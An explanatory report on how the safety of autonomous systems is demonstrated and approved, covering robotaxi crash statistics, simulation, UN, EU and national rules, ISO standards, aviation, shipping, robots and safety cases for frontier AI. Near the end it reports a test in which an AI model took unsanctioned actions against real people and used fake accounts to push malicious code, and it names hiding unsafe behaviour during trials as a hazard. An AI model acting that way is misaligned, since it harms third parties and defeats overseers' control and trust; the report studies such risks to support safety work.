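*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) includes the other companies by studying the mix of crashes instead of the rate. A language model sorted their crash reports into the categories used in a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Crashes in which one car turned across another's path made up less than half the share they do among human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was also much smaller. In the more serious rear-end crashes, another vehicle usually hit the driverless car from behind. These results agree with Waymo's, but they can't show whether the other companies' cars crash more or less often than human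 drivers do. The finding about turning also depends partly on how well the model sorted the reports.

Jang also found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside, which left fewer people who could be injured. This explained about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often a crash injured someone. Waymo replies to this general point that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer for the overall result, but empty cars still give driverless cars an advantage in the injury figures themselves.

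### Which questions are still open?

Waymo's service has had far fewer injury and airbag crashes per mile than the average human driver on ordinary streets in the cities where it has driven most. Two separate groups have found this, and none of the known biases is large enough to account for the whole difference.

The record doesn't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. Any fatal crash should be among the three in the top row above, unless Waymo had not yet obtained the police report. If none of the three was fatal, the record shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That limit matches the national death rate for 2025, so even a record with no fatal crashes would barely show that the cars are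 no worse than human drivers. If one was fatal, the limit rises to 1.75. The comparison is approximate because the national rate counts people killed, not fatal crashes, and includes freeways and motorcycles.

This may change fairly soon. If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the human rate, in line with the other outcomes, it has about an 87% chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths, which would pass RAND's simpler test. At its mid-2026 pace, it would reach that distance around the end of 2027. Luck will affect the count, and so will other drivers, because Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault. It would include a death like the one in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), in which another car knocked a man into a Waymo in Dallas.

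Waymo's comparison and the IIHS study also leave out freeways, which account for 22% of the crashes human drivers report to the police (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The failures that led California to restrict Waymo in November 2026 happened on freeways, so they don't conflict with the good record on city streets.

The record also compares the cars with average drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A regulator may want to know whether a robotaxi is as safe as a careful, sober person. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for careful, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

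### Why does old evidence lose its value?

When safety engineers discussed the RAND study on a mailing list, Martyn Thomas added in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016) that the cars would have to drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. Conditions must also match when someone uses a fleet's past record to predict its future. The formula assumes a constant crash rate, but companies keep changing the software and the places where the cars drive.

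Strictly speaking, a new software version is a new driver with no miles. Waymo combines all its versions in one record, arguing that separating them would leave too little data on each. It also notes that its mileage has grown so quickly that recent versions account for most of the record. Combining versions is a reasonable way to measure how the service has performed so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next release, because an update could make the software much worse in one rare situation while barely changing its average performance.

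How long it takes to check a software update by counting crashes depends on how severe the crashes are. Waymo drives about 3.9 million miles a week. Human drivers covering the same miles would have a crash with a serious injury roughly every 5 million miles, so about 14 million miles without one, or less than four weeks of driving, would show that a new version was better than human drivers. For deaths, the same test would take 16 months, and Waymo will have replaced the software long before then. Evidence about deaths therefore has to carry over from one version to the next. Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to do this. It treats the old version's record as prior evidence about the new one, but somebody still has to argue that the update didn't introduce a new hazard.

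Similarly, a safety record from some cities may not apply to new ones. Waymo's results cover five areas, while its service has spread to fifteen cities. The human benchmark for injury crashes ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so driving conditions differ between cities. None of the cities compared in the March 2026 figures had significant snow, and more miles in Phoenix would not show how the cars brake on ice.

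Failures may not be independent either. The seven Waymo cars that entered freeway construction zones on one day shared a design error. Such an error can stay hidden through hundreds of millions of miles and then affect many cars at once. A calculation that assumes miles are independent would give this a probability near zero.

### Can simulation replace the miles?

Unlike road tests, simulation can provide rare situations on demand. Engineers can simulate a child stepping out from behind a parked car a thousand times without hurting anyone, change the lighting, and repeat every test after each update.

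Simulation is less reliable for estimating how often a car will crash. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines the remaining risk as an average over every scenario the system may meet, weighted by how likely each one is. To generate those scenarios, a simulator needs models of the car and the world. If the simulated pedestrians are more predictable than real ones, the car will look safer than it is, and running more simulations will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The paper calls for researchers to prove an upper limit on the real risk instead, which would require them to bound the simulator's error too.

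*TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. The software crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, more than 2,000 times as often as a human driver. Simulation is a very efficient way to find such faults, since a road test with the same results would have involved a real crash every 240 miles. But the software received perfect information about the objects around it, so the test couldn't reveal perception failures. The result also doesn't show how much of the crash rate comes from the planner and how much from unrealistic simulated traffic.

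Simulation has also provided some evidence about deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This makes it more plausible that the cars will save lives. However, a collection of human crashes contains only the mistakes that people make, so it would have been unlikely to include anything like the Cruise accident in San Francisco.

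## What must be shown before an autonomous system is approved?

The driving that could prove a robotaxi causes fewer deaths than human drivers mostly happens after it enters service, so an authority that must approve it beforehand has to judge other evidence. Many governments now broadly agree on what that evidence should be for road vehicles.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. They cover any system that can do all the driving within its operational design domain, including one that may hand control back to a person. They exclude driver assistance.

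The forum voted twice because its members belong to two treaties. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote, which was unanimous. A manufacturer with approval in one of these countries can sell the vehicle in the others without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for countries to recognize each other's approvals. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes rules under the 1998 agreement as templates that each country can choose to turn into domestic law.

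The secretary of the working party that drafted the rules expects them to take effect in January 2027. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) put the date about a month after the vote, but governments normally have about six months to object before a new regulation under the 1958 agreement takes effect.

The system must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The second requirement is difficult to measure because the crash rate of competent and careful drivers isn't known. A manufacturer can compare its car with a model of a careful driver in one situation, such as another car cutting in, but it has to use many of these comparisons to argue that the car as a whole is safe enough.

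Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the rules. In the safety case, the manufacturer describes the operational design domain, including its road types, speed limits, weather and lighting. The manufacturer also identifies the hazards and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable, using evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. It has to show that its simulator is credible, and the authority can ask for demonstrations or more tests.

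The company must also show that it has a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities for finding and dealing with hazards throughout the vehicle's life. Internal and external auditors must check this system periodically. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division at the time of the Tempe crash, so it would have struggled to meet this requirement.

After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to update its hazard analysis. The vehicles must store data for this purpose. York's SACE guidance does not cover the period after the system enters service.

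The rules have few fixed pass marks. One requirement in the draft was that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, from the German trade magazine Autohaus, describes the demands on driving skill as modest.

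Software changes much faster than standards do, which is a good reason to avoid fixed tests. But without them, the result depends heavily on the skill and independence of whoever reads the safety case. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, who failed to notice that many of its hazards were still unresolved.

### Amendments before the rules take effect

Governments began proposing changes before the rules had come into force. GlobalAutoRegs lists the two versions as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, and records a request for a mandate to amend both. The drafting group met in Sydney in October 2026. In papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), British officials pointed out that some requirements have no matching provision for assessing them, and that the definition of a "critical occurrence", which helps determine what manufacturers have to report,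 is logically inconsistent.

The European Commission proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet. The seven Waymo cars that drove into freeway construction zones on one day show why such a plan might be useful. Japan raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. Investigators may struggle to trace the cause of an accident in such a car, and engineers can't examine its decisions separately from its perception, as the York method assumes they can.

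The Commission also wants manufacturers to track warning signs such as near misses, which happen far more often than deaths and could reveal a bad software update sooner. It reported a trial on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. The results are promising, but driverless cars may give different warning signs from human drivers.

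### The EU's earlier rules

The EU has had its own approval rules since August 2022, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They cover fully automated vehicles that operate within a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two points or park themselves. The Commission most recently amended the regulation in March 2026, but the original version already contained the kind of numbers that are mostly absent from the UN rules.

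One number concerns a vehicle or cyclist that moves into the automated car's lane. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment, assuming both keep their speeds, is at least

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is how fast the car is closing on the other road user and $\beta$ is the car's maximum braking. The first term is the time needed to brake. The car also needs $\rho$ seconds to react, and it loses about $\tau/2$ seconds because it takes $\tau$ seconds to reach full braking.

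For an ordinary car, the regulation assumes a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, then 0.3 seconds to reach full braking of 6 m/s². If another vehicle cuts in and the car is closing on it at 60 km/h, the car must avoid a collision whenever it has at least 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres. A shuttle with standing passengers must avoid one only when it has at least 3.63 seconds, or about 60 metres, because the regulation assumes it brakes at 2.4 m/s² to avoid throwing them over. This protects the passengers but leaves more of the risk with the person who cut in. The limits apply in all weather, so a car on ice would have to drive slowly enough to meet them with weaker braking.

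On urban and rural roads, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must also avoid any pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. Uber's car in Tempe was still travelling at 39 miles an hour (63 km/h) when it hit Elaine Herzberg, so the first requirement would not have covered that crash, but a general duty to avoid "reasonably foreseeable collisions" would have.

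The EU defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable service. This is a lower standard than the UN's careful driver, although manufacturers must also consider data on careful drivers where it exists. A footnote suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 miles an hour, that is about 2.7 times stricter than the American death rate in the RAND calculation. Proving that a system meets the target through driving alone would require about 750 million miles without a death, which would take Waymo almost four years at its mid-2026 pace. The target is optional, and manufacturers can use another measure if they can justify their choice.

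Some of the rules about decisions might not have prevented the Cruise accident in San Francisco. After a collision, the vehicle must aim to stop and to perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which brings it to a standstill in the safest possible place. It can't resume normal operation until self-checks or an operator confirm that it is in a safe state. Cruise's car did stop, but then tried to pull over with a woman underneath. Its software could have treated pulling over as the required manoeuvre, and a self-check of the car would not necessarily have detected her. In October 2026, British officials raised related questions about the UN rules, including what a vehicle should do after a collision has caused it to stop.

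The EU regulation covers remote staff better. If the vehicle depends on remote help, the manufacturer's scenarios must include failures and hazards that arise from that help. The vehicle must also record each request to a remote operator and each reply, so investigators could reconstruct an exchange like the one in Austin about the school bus.

### Does approval resolve the uncertainty?

Under the 2022 regulation, the authority or a technical service acting for it checks the manufacturer's safety argument through targeted spot checks and tests. If the authority is satisfied, the remaining risk legally counts as acceptable for the vehicle to enter service. The manufacturer stays responsible for safety afterwards.

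*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that this process never resolves the uncertainty about how the vehicle will behave. Traditional approval relies on inspecting parts and testing them in a laboratory, which can't fully reveal how an automated car will interact with people on an open street. According to Eriksson, European regulators have responded by limiting where the car may drive, testing its overall behaviour in scenarios instead of the workings of each part, and continuing the assessment on public roads. This last step removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects of an experiment that keeps expanding.

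The text of the regulation gives this argument considerable support. A manufacturer may depart from the standard scenario limits if it documents its own safety measures and assumptions, and data from vehicles in service must then support them. People therefore share the road with the car while the manufacturer is still finding out whether some of its assumptions are right.

But no approval process could remove all of this uncertainty in advance, because that would take too many miles of driving. An authority that insisted on it would have to refuse every such vehicle, and if the vehicles are safer than human drivers, refusing them would lead to more deaths. The alternative is to run the experiment well, by starting in a small domain, collecting the data and stopping quickly when something goes wrong. Eriksson's objection about consent still applies, because pedestrians can't opt out of the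 experiment as passengers can. For that reason alone, regulators should probably publish more of what they learn.

The FIA, a federation of motoring organisations, takes a similar view of the new UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). It calls them the start of an evolving framework and says people should not treat them as definitive validation of the technology.

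### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopts a standard close to the UN's. It requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This settled a question on which the Law Commission's consultation had found no majority.

The Act requires a company to obtain authorisation for a vehicle and take responsibility for how it drives. An operator also needs a licence if nobody in the vehicle can take over. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to be central to Britain's technical requirements, and the Act to add authorisation, licensing and monitoring. In July 2026, the government still had to write much of the secondary legislation.

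The draft Statement of Safety Principles covers matters such as obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards, adapting to weather and protecting vulnerable road users. ITS UK, the transport technology association, calls the draft a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. A company preparing a safety case would need these, because "anticipate hazards" is about as vague as "keep a safe distance" was before researchers turned it into a formula.

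In the United States, manufacturers still certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard covers automated driving. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA was preparing driving tests in July 2026 that were intended to let manufacturers know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. This is very different from the UN's approach, partly because federal law, as Sidley notes, requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which a judgement about a safety case is not. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not turn the UN text into regulations.

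The American vote for the UN rules still has some effect. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country under the 1998 agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting the rules, and to notify the forum in writing if it decides that it can't. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance for companies. The proposed topics include safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and behaviour after a crash, and the consultation runs until 31 July 2027.

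NHTSA is removing requirements written for human drivers. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no person will ever drive. This seems reasonable in itself, since nobody would press the pedal. But the old requirements assumed a competent driver, and the agency has not yet written rules to replace that assumption.

China has already made the idea binding. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it published a mandatory standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. In January, a Chinese representative told the UN working party that the country's regulation would build on the draft global text and add more detailed provisions.

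### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

These laws mostly specify what manufacturers must demonstrate, and manufacturers turn to technical standards for methods. ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise without a fault.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Change the design or restrict where the car drives, then test again | Confirm that the car behaves as expected |
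| Unknown | Search for these through analysis, simulation and road tests | No action needed until somebody finds them |

The aim is to make both hazardous groups small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", the circumstances that expose a weakness in the design. For Waymo's freeway software, one might be cones that close a lane beside fast traffic. Once engineers know of this condition, they can test the software under it as often as they like. Unknown hazards are harder because nobody can count them directly. Claims about how few remain have the same statistical limits as claims based on test miles.

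The EU regulation has made this idea part of the law. Its definition of "operational safety" covers missed detections, fog, glare and foreseeable human mistakes when the vehicle itself has no fault.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI components in road vehicles. The two earlier standards don't explain how to show that a set of training images is adequate, or how to derive a requirement for a neural network from a requirement for the car. ISO/PAS 8800 covers both, along with safety analysis of the trained model, the argument that the model is safe, and monitoring in use. In this it resembles York's AMLAS method, but ISO/PAS 8800 is specific to cars.

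Neither document sets a maximum crash rate or a minimum accuracy that every car must meet. ISO/PAS 8800 is also provisional, because ISO must turn a publicly available specification (PAS) into a full standard or withdraw it within six years. Manufacturers can cite both documents in a safety case, but they must still justify their own targets.

### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Despite its name, this is a driver-assistance system. It can steer, accelerate and brake, but a person must pay attention throughout and remains responsible for the car. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, states the general principle, as published by the EU, that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control". The Dutch approval therefore doesn't allow the car to drive itself, and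 the new UN rules on automated driving don't apply to this system.

RDW then argued for its adoption across the EU. *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reported in June that Sweden's transport authority had urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. The 2022 regulation requires fully automated vehicles to obey speed limits. An assistance system can have more freedom because a driver is legally responsible for its speed, but speeding is just as dangerous to pedestrians in either case.

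The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, also criticised the approval process. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it warned that a committee, meeting in private, could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across Europe on the basis of one country's approval.

Outsiders can't examine the evidence behind that approval. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reported that RDW would not explain publicly how it evaluated the system or why it concluded that the system was safe, saying that releasing the details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails obtained through a public-records request showed that Tesla had been pressing RDW to keep the documents confidential since late 2024.

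Reuters had reported in June that Tesla had also given several European regulators inflated safety figures from the United States. RDW said it did not rely on those figures and had done its own extensive testing on closed tracks and public roads, but it didn't specify how it measured safety. Its tests may have been thorough, but without the criteria or results, a Swedish official or an independent researcher has little reason to be confident that they were.

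Tesla may have good commercial reasons to protect its software and training data, but there seems to be less reason to withhold from the public how many kilometres RDW drove, what counted as a failure or how often the driver had to intervene. The most important missing evidence concerns the driver. The system's safety depends on people staying alert while the car does most of the driving, an assumption that failed in Tempe.

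### Aircraft

To certify an aircraft, the manufacturer and the aviation authority first agree on the requirements. The manufacturer then supplies analyses and tests to show that the design meets them. When existing rules don't fit a new design, the authority can write special conditions for it, as China's did for EHang's pilotless aircraft.

Machine learning is hard to fit into this system because the usual software standard, DO-178C, relies on tracing requirements to code. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance that covers AI that assists a person or works in a team with one, but not more autonomous AI. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards formal rules.

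The American FAA is further from setting detailed requirements. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, whose training has finished, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience. This approach suits an industry that can introduce a new tool in a pilot's display long before letting it fly the aircraft, but it offers no quick route to approval for an aircraft with no pilot.

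Both agencies still lack a shared industry standard. SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation electronics, have been writing one together since 2019, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. It would set out a development process for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, initially for models that stop learning before they enter service. It was still a draft at the end of 2025. Until the agencies accept such a standard, each manufacturer has to negotiate how to show that a learned component is safe.

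The rules for drones depend on the risk. In Europe, the operator of a medium-risk drone generally has to submit a structured risk assessment to the national authority and get its permission before flying. This is closer to a safety case for a particular use and place than an airliner's certificate is.

### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been preparing a code for autonomous cargo ships. Under the timetable its safety committee agreed in June 2025, a voluntary code was due for adoption in May 2026. Governments would then gather experience with it before adopting a mandatory version by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032.

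The code sets goals and leaves the choice of technology open. Its drafts require a description of how the ship will operate, a risk assessment and an "operational envelope", which plays much the same role as a car's operational design domain. The ship also needs fallback states for when it can't continue normally. Stopping a ship is rarely as simple as pulling over a car, because a ship without power can drift into traffic or onto rocks.

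A human master remains responsible for the ship, however autonomous it is, but need not be on board. This gives the authorities somebody to hold responsible, but it doesn't show that a master ashore could correct a bad decision in time. The state whose flag the ship flies has to approve the ship, often with help from a classification society, a private body that inspects ships. The code also doesn't cover some vessels already in service, such as the Estelle in Stockholm, a passenger ferry that would still depend on national rules.

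### Machinery and robots

The main new law for robots in factories, warehouses and buildings is EU Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers of most machines can assess their own compliance. They must carry out a risk assessment, compile a technical file and declare that the machine meets the safety requirements.

Safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" are an exception. They need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised for this work. Suppose a company sold a version of York's package robot in the EU, with a neural network that stops the robot when it detects a person. The exception would clearly apply if the network kept learning in the building, but people could disagree about whether a network is "self-evolving" if its training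 ended before the sale.

Autonomous mobile machines must either work in an enclosed, protected zone or be able to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. Many of Amazon's warehouse robots work in such zones, while a package robot in an office corridor would need to detect obstacles. Software that performs safety functions must also be able to record data about its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year in case an authority asks for them.

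The law doesn't require a safety case as such. A risk assessment can list the blind corner and the speed limit that deals with it without explaining why that limit makes the robot safe enough. This is probably adequate for a simple machine, but a reviewer would most need to see that explanation for a robot that chooses its own actions around people.

### How the sectors compare

Authorities in most sectors now expect a safety argument, or at least a documented risk assessment, before an autonomous system enters service, but they rarely let the public read it. The United States asks for less in advance than the other road regimes, yet its recall filings and crash reports have revealed more about robotaxi failures than most approval systems would. The crash reports may become less detailed, because NHTSA proposed in a 2026 notice to renew its crash-reporting programme for three years with streamlined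 requirements.

| Sector | Approval before use? | Safety case required? | Who reviews it? | What do authorities or companies publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles, UN Regulation 185 (expected from January 2027) | Yes, in countries that apply it | Yes | National approval authority | The rules; incident reports go to authorities, and confidentiality is still under discussion |
| Road vehicles, EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | Yes in substance: a documented safety concept and argument | Approval authority or its technical service | The rules; safety documents and in-service reports go to authorities |
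| Road vehicles, Britain | Yes, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | Evidence against the safety principles; details still to come | Government authorities | Draft principles; the Act provides for reports on performance |
| Road vehicles, United States | No federal approval; some states require permits | Not federally | No federal reviewer before release | Recall filings and crash reports |
| Passenger aircraft | Yes | A safety assessment against agreed requirements | Aviation authority | Rules, special conditions and certificates, but not usually the analyses |
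| Cargo ships | Yes, by the flag state; the IMO's first code is voluntary | A risk assessment and a description of operations | Flag state, often with a classification society | The code, but not usually a ship's risk assessment |
| Machinery and robots, EU (from January 2027) | Only for some machines, including those with self-evolving safety functions | No, but a risk assessment and technical file | The manufacturer, or a notified body where the law requires one | A declaration of conformity; authorities can request the file |

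## Do these methods extend to general-purpose AI models and agents?

Under the rules for cars and ships, manufacturers have to describe where and how their systems will operate. The developer of a large language model can't give a useful description, because people use the same model to write letters, fix software and look up drug doses. Many of these models also work as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, so they count as autonomous systems in the sense used here.

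### Why did researchers propose safety cases for them?

By 2024, sixteen AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. Following a framework doesn't make a model safe if the thresholds are wrong. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed a safety case for each of the most capable, or "frontier", models. The developer would have to justify the thresholds as well as show that the model is below them.

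They also doubted that regulators could write detailed rules for a technology that changes quickly and that its developers understand best. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took up the idea. In *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) argued that safety cases could help companies keep the commitments they made to governments. Experts disagree widely about how dangerous these models are, and UK AISI gives this as a reason to publish draft safety cases early, so that critics can scrutinise and improve them.

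Safety engineers were less impressed by the drafts. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that the success of safety cases in other industries supports using them for AI only if the AI versions use those industries' methods. They found that most AI proposals deal only with the decision to release a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. In their own example, they use evidence from development, release and the period afterwards to support the claim that a model does not help people make weapons. For instance, the developer might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then add guardrails because that training is imperfect.

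### The BIG argument

York's engineers also proposed a way to connect the new work on AI models with their existing methods for robots. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the safety case into four linked arguments ("BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded). The last column gives a hypothetical example in which the package robot uses a language model to plan its routes.

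| Argument | Main claim | Package robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed | People who never receive a package still share the corridors with the robot |
| System | The whole system is sufficiently safe throughout its life | A separate monitor limits speed at blind corners, whatever route the planner picks |
| Purpose-specific model | A model trained for one job meets its safety requirements | The detector finds people reliably enough |
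| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities don't cause unacceptable outcomes | The language model doesn't hide unsafe behaviour during trials |

The second and third arguments come from SACE and AMLAS. Engineers can make a model safer when they know the context in which it will be used. Habli and colleagues, for example, describe a model that recommends doses of a drug for raising blood pressure in patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause serious harm, and the model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The engineers reduced the model's rate to 8% by changing what it learned from and penalising sudden changes during training. They could do this because they knew which patients the model was for and what would harm them.

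Some capabilities are worrying in any context. Habli and colleagues compare them to a common cause failure, a single fault that affects many systems at once. They recommend that developers first show with high confidence that a model doesn't, for example, undermine human oversight, and that engineers then assess the safety of each use once they know the context. This division of labour seems sensible, but the argument for the general-purpose model is the least developed of the four. It adapts an earlier proposal that, as Habli and colleagues acknowledge, nobody had independently scrutinised.

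### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability

The simplest safety case for a general-purpose model is that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if somebody tried to use it for one. Buhl and colleagues sketch such an "inability argument". Filled in for biological weapons, part of it might look like this:

- Goal G1: The model does not pose unacceptable risk when anyone with a free online account can use it.
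  - Context C1: Risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
  - Context C2: The argument allows for a year of better prompting and tools and for some further training. After that, the developer needs a new safety case.
  - Strategy S1: Argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event.
    - Goal G2: The developer has identified every capability that could lead to one.
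      - Solution Sn1: A report on the risks, which outsiders have checked.
    - Goal G3: A model below the red line for each capability can't cause one. The biological red line is substantial help to a novice who wants to make a known pathogen.
      - Solution Sn2: The results of consulting experts.
    - Goal G4: The model is below the biological red line.
      - Goal G5: It now gives novices little more help than a search engine does.
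        - Solution Sn3: A trial with novices, and a report from experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model.
      - Goal G6: Foreseeable improvements won't take it over the line.
        - Solution Sn4: A forecast based on past trends.

G5 is the easiest claim to test, but the developer has to remove the model's safeguards first, because a refusal doesn't show that the model is unable to help. Suppose 300 novices try the laboratory work with the model's help and all of them fail. By the same reasoning as for test miles, a novice's chance of success could still be about 1%. If one person a year made a serious attempt, and success would kill 1,000 people, the risk could be 100,000 times the limit in C1. Showing directly that the risk was below the limit would take about 30 million novices.

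The developer therefore has to rely on other obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting the materials and releasing the pathogen. These belong under G3, which rests on expert judgement. Habli and colleagues make a related point about a Google DeepMind definition of dangerous capability that covers helping non-experts develop biological threats. The harm requires a hostile person with access to resources, so a claim that appears to be only about the model is also about the society around it.

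A good test result needs an argument that connects it to the claim it supports. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence. A reader can't tell from a test score why the tests represent the attacks that matter.

Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. Several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Those companies could no longer rely on a claim like G5. Buhl and colleagues had expected this and listed three alternatives: that safeguards prevent the harm, that the model reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have checked it. None of these had well-established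 methods. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) rated sixteen possible arguments and gave none the top rating on all three of their criteria: how soon developers could make the argument, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still apply to very powerful systems.

### What fails to carry over?

A general-purpose model has no bounded operational design domain. Its developer can state who has access and which safeguards are running, but not what people will ask. Developers could instead write safety cases for particular applications, which Buhl and colleagues consider a possible fallback if general release becomes too hard to justify. The package robot, for example, would still operate in one building even if a language model planned its routes. However, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*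 warns that a model's supplier may make changes to it that the system owner can't control. The robot's makers might then have a safety case for a version of the planner that the robot no longer uses, unless their contract guaranteed a fixed version.

The hazards are also open-ended. York's method for analysing decisions relies on the robot having a short list of options, which an agent with internet access does not have. In 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, which was their standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious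 code (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)).

AISI no longer enables internet access by default in such tests, but many useful agents need it. STPA may be easier to adapt than York's grid because it starts from losses instead of a list of options, though analysts would still have to decide which losses count. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who makes that decision.

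Another difficulty is that engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and if the severity is human extinction, even a tiny probability appears to give an unlimited risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest using the British test of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. That test lets a company stop when further measures would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth, so it is hard to see how it helps if the possible loss has no limit.

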